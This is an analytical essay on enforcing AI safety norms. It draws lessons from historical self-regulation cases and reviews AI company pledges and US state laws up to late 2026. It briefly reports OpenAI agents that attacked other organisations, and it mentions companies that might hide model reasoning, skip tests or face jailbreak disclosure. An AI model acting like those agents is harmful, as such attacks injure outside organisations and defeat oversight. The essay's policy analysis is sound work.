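Employees at other companies have similar doubts. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models at the two companies, and that some employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

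OpenAI did stop training and shelve a flagship model later in 2026, after its agents had attacked other organisations and the public had found out. By then executives had a much stronger reason to accept a delay than two emails had given them. A careful culture makes it more likely that somebody will warn of a problem early, when a delay is less disruptive. For a warning to stop a launch, the company also has to give someone who isn't responsible for the release date the power to postpone it.

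## Enforcement without a law: six cases from other fields

An employee's warning stops a launch only if somebody has the power to postpone it. Usually nobody has that power over competing companies, so a leader that wants its rivals to hold back needs another way to make them. People in other fields have faced the same problem. Nuclear physicists tried to keep fission secret, biologists paused some genetic experiments, chemical and nuclear power companies policed themselves after disasters, and Google gave other companies a deadline for fixing their software. Where a norm held, somebody could usually penalize those who broke it, often somebody other than the person who had proposed it.

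### One refusal in 1939

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, the process might sustain itself in a chain reaction and perhaps power a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to accept a majority decision. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. Leading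 British physicists and a competing group in Washington also went along.

That left Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris, whose team had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons. He refused in early April, and on 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. By then the Columbia group had stopped withholding its own results and published them.

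Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history, attributed Joliot's refusal mainly to a letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He hoped to develop nuclear power, and might have had trouble raising money for it if someone else published first. He also doubted that everybody would keep to the agreement, which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.

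Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. This gives some support to the idea that a leader's request carries more weight. But Fermi had written to Joliot in February, two days after Szilard first did, describing his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. Joliot had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first if Joliot held back.

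In the copying condition, s was the credit that a silent physicist would lose to one who published. Szilard argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, they could read Joliot's while he couldn't read theirs, so he would eventually have to join them. Fermi wasn't convinced, and Columbia never tried it. One group's decision to publish was enough to end the plan, as with GPT-2 eighty years later.

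### How journal editors succeeded in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing work on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld his paper on reactors and persuaded a few others, one at a time, to do the same. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He kept this quiet only because George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of.

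Persuading people individually didn't stop every sensitive paper from being published. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a paper on making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, because they hadn't seen their work's connection with fission.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors on his own initiative to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group allowed the harmless papers to be published and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit planned to publish these later with their original dates, so that the physicists would still get credit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, without government help.

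The editors removed most of the incentive to publish. In 1939, a physicist who kept quiet could lose credit for a discovery to one who didn't, but once no American journal would print such work, an American competitor couldn't gain by submitting it. Delayed papers also kept their original dates, so physicists lost less by waiting.

But the war helped Breit a great deal. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and Joliot's closest colleagues were escaping to England. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Even in 1939, an editor might have delayed Joliot's April paper, at least until he found a French journal. The paper appeared in *Nature*, a British journal that Szilard's allies had expected to cooperate.

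### A pause that biologists kept

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would have put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself. The other would have joined self-copying DNA to genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Many biologists feared that bacteria carrying these combinations could escape from a laboratory and infect people.

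The people asking for the pause were among those with the most to lose from it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method for copying genes in bacteria, both signed. Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a tumour virus. This is close to the costly signal in Hermalin's model, because other biologists could see that the leaders were giving up work they wanted to do.

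Some biologists thought the precautions would do harm. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at a 1973 meeting that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. He thought "it behooves us to accept some risk".

Even so, there is no well-known case of a laboratory breaking the moratorium before scientists met at Asilomar in California. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) dates that meeting to 24–27 February 1975, so the pause lasted about seven months. The meeting replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. These included physical barriers and, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains, biological ones. Scientists could then resume much of the work.

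Berg and the others had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to draw up rules. The NIH issued them in 1976, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost several grants and his position as a department head.

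Biologists observed the original pause before the NIH rules existed, so they must have had other reasons to comply. They knew that colleagues who supported the pause would review their next grant applications. They also had little to gain from a secret experiment, because they would get credit for it only by publishing it, which would reveal the violation. Waiting was easier too, since they expected a decision within months.

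The moratorium also came just before the technique was worth much money. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with recombinant DNA, and the NIH rules did not bind private companies. If a dozen such companies had already been competing to sell products in 1974, Berg's letter would have been a much harder test of what leading scientists can achieve by example.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

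In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry fell, from 30% favourable in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes set out more than 100 practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

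The codes required companies to take certain steps but didn't set targets. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Members graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for that.

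King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used reports that American factories have to file on their toxic emissions, and had data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme. To compare different chemicals, King and Lenox weighted each by its danger:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ pounds that count as a reportable spill)

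A company has to report a spill of arsenic if it reaches one pound, but a spill of isopropyl alcohol only if it reaches 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than that got a worse score. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones.

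Firms in the programme polluted more for their line of business than firms outside it. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect if companies joined to protect their reputations. King and Lenox thought a company like DuPont had so much at stake that it would gain by joining even if others took advantage of its efforts.

In the main comparison, members of Responsible Care then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That method relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss an effect. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but found no sign that it made them better.

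The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the leaders did change their industry, but mostly by exposing other companies to criticism.

Their main explanation for the members' poor results is opportunism. A company could sign the codes, look as responsible as DuPont, and do very little, because outsiders couldn't easily tell the difference. If it later had an accident, it could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Other possible explanations are that members reported their emissions more honestly at the start or had already made the cheapest reductions.

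Later research supports the pessimistic reading. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for existing differences between firms that joined the programme and those that didn't. They found that plants in the programme polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap was equivalent to roughly four years of average reductions.

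By 2002 the industry was replacing its codes. It had a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named impartial checks as a feature that successful programmes share. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khaneha, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

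One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a pollution programme without showing that the company pollutes less. Evaluators face the same problem at an AI company if they are allowed to check that it has a safety procedure but can't see whether the procedure works. Outside checks are also weak if nothing happens to a company that fails them.

### Nuclear companies that could punish each other

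The American nuclear power industry began policing itself after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. On the advice of a presidential commission, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread good practice. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, owned by 26 companies, every two years, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

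Claims Journal (2010) reports that chief executives had to attend a meeting about INPO's evaluations, and that those whose plants performed poorly had to explain to their peers what they would do about it. Executives attributed INPO's success more to this private criticism than to fines, federal authority or public embarrassment.

Peer pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the chemical industry had it too. Its association held thousands of meetings a year and regarded shaming as its best tool. But INPO sent in its own inspectors, so executives couldn't describe their plants however they wished. It could also act against a company that ignored it. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some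 companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems.

Insurance added a financial penalty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a company must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. INPO's inspections also affect the price. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he doesn't treat insurance as enough by itself. Another insurer already covered operators for harm to outsiders when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

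Reactors improved under INPO, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Its chief executive testified in 2010 that a typical reactor had gone from producing about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to about 91%, and from seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. Over the same period, government regulation became stricter in response to the accident, and operators gained experience. All the plants were under INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did.

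INPO also had an easier task than an association of AI companies would. Power companies mostly served separate regions under regulated prices, so one that closed a reactor for repairs rarely lost customers to another. They believed that a second serious accident anywhere could ruin them all, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

### Google's 90-day deadline

Software companies used to take months to fix flaws reported to them privately, and some companies never fixed them. In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team reports each flaw privately to the software's maker, which then has 90 days to fix it. If there is no fix by then, Project Zero publishes the details.

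Google doesn't need the software maker's consent to publish a flaw it has already found. Once it publishes, attackers can exploit the flaw and customers can see that the company was slow to fix it. A company that could previously ignore a report with few consequences now has a strong reason to fix the flaw before Google publishes.

The threat works only if companies believe it. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained that Google was putting customers at risk to make a point. The objection was fair because the people most exposed had done nothing wrong. But if Google had negotiated each case, companies would have had good reason to ask for more time. The next month Google added a fixed grace period of 14 days for companies with a fix nearly ready.

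Project Zero's own figures suggest that companies took the deadline seriously. It reported 376 flaws under the standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, and companies had fixed 351 of them, or 93%, by early 2022. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These figures don't show what would have happened without a deadline, and large companies were improving their security for other reasons. Ashish Arora and colleagues provide better evidence that publication matters. In a 2010 study of earlier flaws, they found that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

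Google's deadline had a precedent. Since 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, had been publishing flaws after 45 days. But Google could pay some of the world's best researchers to find flaws that others missed, and it could annoy Microsoft and Apple without much risk to itself. Its technical lead mattered because it gave Google a steady supply of flaws to publish.

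### What made the difference

| Case | Who could break the norm | Would others notice? | Who could impose a cost? | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories | Yes, but only after publication | Nobody | Research funds | Failed when one refused |
| Fission, 1940 | American laboratories | Yes, before publication | Journal editors | Little | Held |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories with the technique | Probably, since credit required publication | Colleagues, then funders | Little so far | Held until rules replaced it |
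| Responsible Care | Up to 160 or so firms | Rarely | A trade association that expelled nobody | A lot | No clear benefit |
| INPO | 26 companies in 2010 | Yes, through inspections | Peers, an insurer and a regulator | A lot, but little direct competition | Large improvement |
| Project Zero | Any software maker | Yes, at the deadline | Google | Repair costs and reputation | Most fixed in time |

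Szilard's plan failed even though it involved few actors, and INPO succeeded even though large sums of money were at stake. The successful cases have more in common in the other columns, because somebody could usually see a violation and penalize it. Six examples can't prove a rule, though, and some of the successes had other advantages. The war helped Breit, and nuclear executives had just watched an accident nearly ruin their industry.

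The leader's standing mattered in different ways. Berg's group could show that it was giving up its own work, and Google had the skill to find the flaws. DuPont's prominence did not make smaller chemical companies cleaner. Breit had found the editors all the other fission researchers depended on, though he was not the leading researcher himself.

### What AI has and what it lacks

Only a handful of companies can train the most powerful models, which makes coordination easier. But Szilard's plan involved about as many groups, and it failed when one refused.

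Some violations are easy to see. Critics quickly noticed when Google and xAI released models without safety reports in 2025. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether a company has skipped an internal test, trained a model in a way that hides its reasoning, or sped up its research. The biologists had to publish an experiment to benefit from it, but an AI company can use a secret model to improve its products or build the next model. Embedded evaluators make this kind of conduct more visible at Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, at OpenAI.

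AI has no equivalent of the journal editors of 1940. A company can release a model on its own website, and the leading developers no longer publish much of their most important research. The suppliers of computing power come closest, since every developer needs chips and data centres. But Nvidia makes money when its customers race, and its chief executive has rejected a slowdown. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres, but they also have stakes in leading developers and build their own models. A supplier that turned away a careless developer would lose a very large customer, while the journals lost only a few papers.

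Large customers may be better placed to enforce a norm. Many banks and hospitals already refuse to buy software from a company that hasn't passed a security audit, and each could ask for an outside evaluation of an AI model in the same way, without waiting for the others. Customers have less reason to care about dangers that arise inside the developer or affect other people, so their demands would probably improve the safety of products more than that of research.

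Insurers could also demand inspections. Trout found in late 2025 that the AI insurance then on sale covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. He proposes one specialised insurer for catastrophes, ideally owned by the developers. It would inspect every developer and pay for safety research that none would fund alone. He doubts that companies would form it voluntarily. American nuclear operators had been jointly responsible for the cost of a major accident since 1975, but they set up INPO only after Three Mile Island.

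AI companies also have less reason than the nuclear operators did to police each other. People frightened by Three Mile Island tended to oppose all reactors, but a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Claude or Gemini the same day. An accident may therefore help a company's competitors unless it is bad enough to turn the public against AI in general, which Trout thinks could happen. He sees the beginnings of a shared body in the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, but thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO.

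A leading developer could copy Project Zero without waiting for any of this. It could test a competitor's public model, report a serious fault privately and publish the details after a fixed time. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, but by agreement and with some safeguards relaxed. Without an agreement, the tester would see only what a customer sees, and the competitor could close its account. Software makers can usually fix a bug within 90 days, but nobody knows how to make a model resist every jailbreak, so publishing a jailbreak could help attackers for as long as the model stays in use. The deadline would work best for faults that a competitor could fix but hasn't, such as a filter that fails whenever someone writes in another language.

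## From company practice to government agreements and law

A government can penalise a careless developer without waiting for a customer, an insurer or a competitor to do it. Since 2023 governments have turned several voluntary practices of AI companies into public pledges, and some into law, but they have mostly adopted the least demanding parts. California, New York and Illinois have decided to require large developers to publish a safety framework, but California and New York don't require a developer to stop if its safeguards aren't ready.

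### Why lawmakers start with what companies already do

Karnofsky had hoped that governments would adopt rules companies had already tried out, and by early 2026 this had partly happened. Much of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing consisted of a requirement to have a safety framework, but he saw nothing close to passing that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a measure would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do.

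Suppose a bill would require developers to publish a safety framework and to protect their models' weights against theft by a foreign government. A company that objects to publishing a framework has to explain why it can't do what a dozen others already do. But every company can truthfully testify that nobody has yet achieved the security against foreign governments that the bill would require. Lawmakers who want the bill to pass will probably keep the framework requirement and drop the security requirement.

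A leading company's example helps the case for requiring a practice by law because it shows that the practice doesn't ruin a business. The company also has a reason to want the law, because rivals can't take advantage of its restraint if the law binds them too.

The history of state bills fits Karnofsky's account. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, compared six of them with European rules, the pledge companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. The most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, which contains neither requirement.

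According to the Institute for Law & AI, an early version of New York's RAISE Act required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster and let the state sue for $10 million to $30 million. The final version dropped the safeguard requirement, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation, and adopted much of California's approach.

It is harder to say whose example lawmakers followed. Frameworks began with METR and Anthropic, when OpenAI had the best model. The computing threshold in most of the state bills came from an order President Biden signed in 2023. CSIS thinks the state, European and company rules developed together, because the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape them all. A company can therefore influence a law by joining the discussions as well as by setting an example, and large companies have more staff to send.

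### Seven agreements and laws

The table shows where each agreement or law stood in early December 2026.

| | What it took from company practice | Whom it binds | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Tests by staff and outsiders, public safety reports, rewards for finding flaws | 16 companies that signed | None | Never withdrawn |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety frameworks, risk thresholds, the promise to stop | 20 companies that signed | None | Still stand, though several signatories have weakened their own promises to stop |
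| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Frameworks, safety reports, outside evaluation | Companies that sign; the AI Act behind it binds all who offer such models in the EU | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, safety reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the framework rule applies above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
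| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frameworks, outside evaluation | Developers of the models it covers, and their evaluators | Unclear | Approved by June 2026 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside evaluators, board oversight | Six companies that signed | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

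The European Act allows much larger fines than California's SB 53. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million under the European Act, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company that has to publish a framework under SB 53, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

AI companies made their most far-reaching promise to stop development at the Seoul summit. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes their pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed, then later weakened or dropped their own pause commitments. They faced no penalty because the pledge doesn't include any.

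The EU code contains a weaker version of this promise. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though each sets its own test for that. Anthropic signed in 2025, so it still has a duty of this kind in Europe even though it dropped the promise from its own policy.

The Accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to monitor their models during training and use, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The Accord also leaves out the "employee-like access" that Amodei and Altman had promised evaluators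 17 days earlier.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the latter date too. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, but no stricter, because the companies choose the auditor and write the standards.

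### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what 16 companies had done about the eight commitments from 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety tests or limits which employees can access its model weights. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

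The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and pictures, averaging 92%. Many earned those points by default because they made no such models, but the eight that made them still averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. On individual questions, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. None earned the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government.

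A company with a low score may have taken steps it didn't disclose. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and security teams have good reasons to keep some details secret. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each described some of their protections, so the need for secrecy only partly excuses the companies that described none.

The results are weak evidence that the pledge spread the leaders' practices. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. The White House may largely have written down what the leading companies were already doing, and the later companies may have signed without changing their practices much. Wang and colleagues can't test this because they have no scores from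 before the pledge.

The first version also left a gap because it covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4. A company could launch a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any obligations under the pledge. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang and colleagues blame some of the poor results on the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor them. They recommend precise promises suited to each company's business, with a public progress report after about six months. The dates in the 2026 Accord are a small step in that direction, but its terms are still vague, and the signatories have not agreed to publish their auditors' findings.

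### How SB 53 rewrote the safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The topics the framework must cover are much like those in the policies companies already had. The table compares the law with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when Newsom signed the bill.

| Subject | Anthropic's policy in 2025 | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
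| Dangerous capabilities | Named thresholds, such as helping people with basic training make a biological weapon | A description of how the company sets and tests thresholds |
| Safeguards | A defined set of protections for models past a threshold | A description of how the company applies safeguards |
| If safeguards aren't ready | No training or release | Nothing |
| Security of model weights | Stronger protection for more dangerous models | A description of the company's security practices |
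| Outside assessment | Advice from outside experts | A description of how the company uses outsiders |
| Changes to the framework | A new public version | A new public version, with reasons, within 30 days of an important change |

California's law keeps the topics that a framework covers but lets each company decide what its framework says about them. Unlike the voluntary policies, the law allows the state to fine a company for breaking its own framework or for making false statements about whether it follows it.

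Suppose company A writes in its framework that its filters will block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, but they block 97%. Company B writes only that it will use appropriate filters, and they block 60%. Under SB 53, A could be fined for breaking its framework, while B has probably obeyed the law. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove numbers from its framework, even if its engineers could meet them.

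In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This separation lets a company keep setting ambitious public goals without legal risk, but the state may be able to enforce only the more cautiously worded document.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The law's text does allow this, but the company would have to explain itself publicly and then publish a risk assessment with each new frontier model. How much these requirements deter a company depends on whether its customers and staff read such documents.

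According to CSIS, lawmakers also added a requirement for outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether and how they use outside evaluators.

California's SB 53 resembles Anthropic's own policy, but it includes security measures that the company's proposal to legislators left out. That proposal, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would have required companies to develop and follow a framework, and CSIS found the omission surprising. The lawmakers evidently didn't just copy Anthropic's draft.

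### Do leaders write rules that burden smaller rivals?

Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Large companies can benefit from rules because the cost of complying often doesn't grow with a company's size. If the required tests and reports cost $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, but 0.02% for a company earning $25 billion.

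The suspicion was reasonable in 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models while OpenAI had a clear lead, because a licence could have kept competitors out. But the laws that passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's proposal would also have exempted start-ups. These exemptions carry a risk, since a small company can build a dangerous model. New York removed an earlier clause that would have covered cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones.

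Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports a different version of the objection from Matt Schruers, the head of a trade group that includes Google and Meta. He argued that conflicting state rules cost small firms most and might drive some of them out of a state. But his example was age-verification laws, which have little to do with safety frameworks for the largest models.

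Several leading developers have lobbied to block or weaken AI rules, which doesn't fit the picture of companies eager to burden their rivals either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to lighten the EU's AI Act while Altman publicly called for regulation. Meta refused to sign the European code. Anthropic did more to support regulation and endorsed SB 53. But it had earlier asked for changes that narrowed SB 1047, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

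The leading companies have influenced these laws mostly by making them less demanding for everyone, including themselves. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only modest evidence of public spirit, because the company was already doing most of what the law required.

### Do voluntary pledges delay stronger law?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that leading AI companies have used voluntary promises to persuade governments that they can regulate themselves. He thinks the companies should have asked lawmakers to make those promises binding.

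The best evidence for this is a letter OpenAI sent Newsom in August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If the state had agreed, a company could have used a voluntary agreement to avoid a binding law.

The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues, but more than three years later Congress has passed no such law. The Trump administration has promoted voluntary agreements while opposing some binding rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, which most leading developers already do. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically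 opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate.

None of this proves that stronger laws would have passed without the pledges. SB 1047 was a stronger bill, and it failed after strong opposition from the industry. An administration hostile to regulation might have blocked the Utah bill even if no company had made a pledge. SB 53 would have been harder to pass if opponents could have said that no company had written a safety framework.

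Tegmark's argument is strongest when companies make a pledge just as lawmakers are ready to act. Companies signed the Accord in the same month that the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's essay and the resignations made regulation unusually popular. If Congress now waits to see how the Accord works, the pledge will have delayed regulation. Karnofsky's account will look more plausible if Congress instead uses the Accord's four layers as the draft of a law.

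### Does law freeze weak practice?

A company that already meets a legal minimum has less reason to go beyond it, and lawmakers rarely return to a subject quickly. SB 53 could therefore entrench the frameworks of 2025 just as they become inadequate for newer models.

So far, state law has moved faster than this objection suggests. California dropped mandatory outside audits in 2025, but the bill Illinois approved the following year includes them, according to CSIS. California must also review its definitions every year. Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it.

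A federal law could end these experiments. Companies can treat a minimum as a starting point only if states remain free to require more. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Under such a law, Illinois probably could not have added its audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed preserving any state law that gives people stronger protection.

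Companies and their executives have spent heavily on this question. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national standard and campaigned against a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal law. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law, with outside audits and tests for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that these audits and tests depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state.

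The Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November are more likely to favour Trahan's version, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to it by the end of the month. President Trump could also veto it. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

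Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Only Anthropic is known to have let outsiders measure this in detail. If Congress required such audits of every leading developer, it would turn one company's recent experiment into law before the rest of the industry had adopted it.
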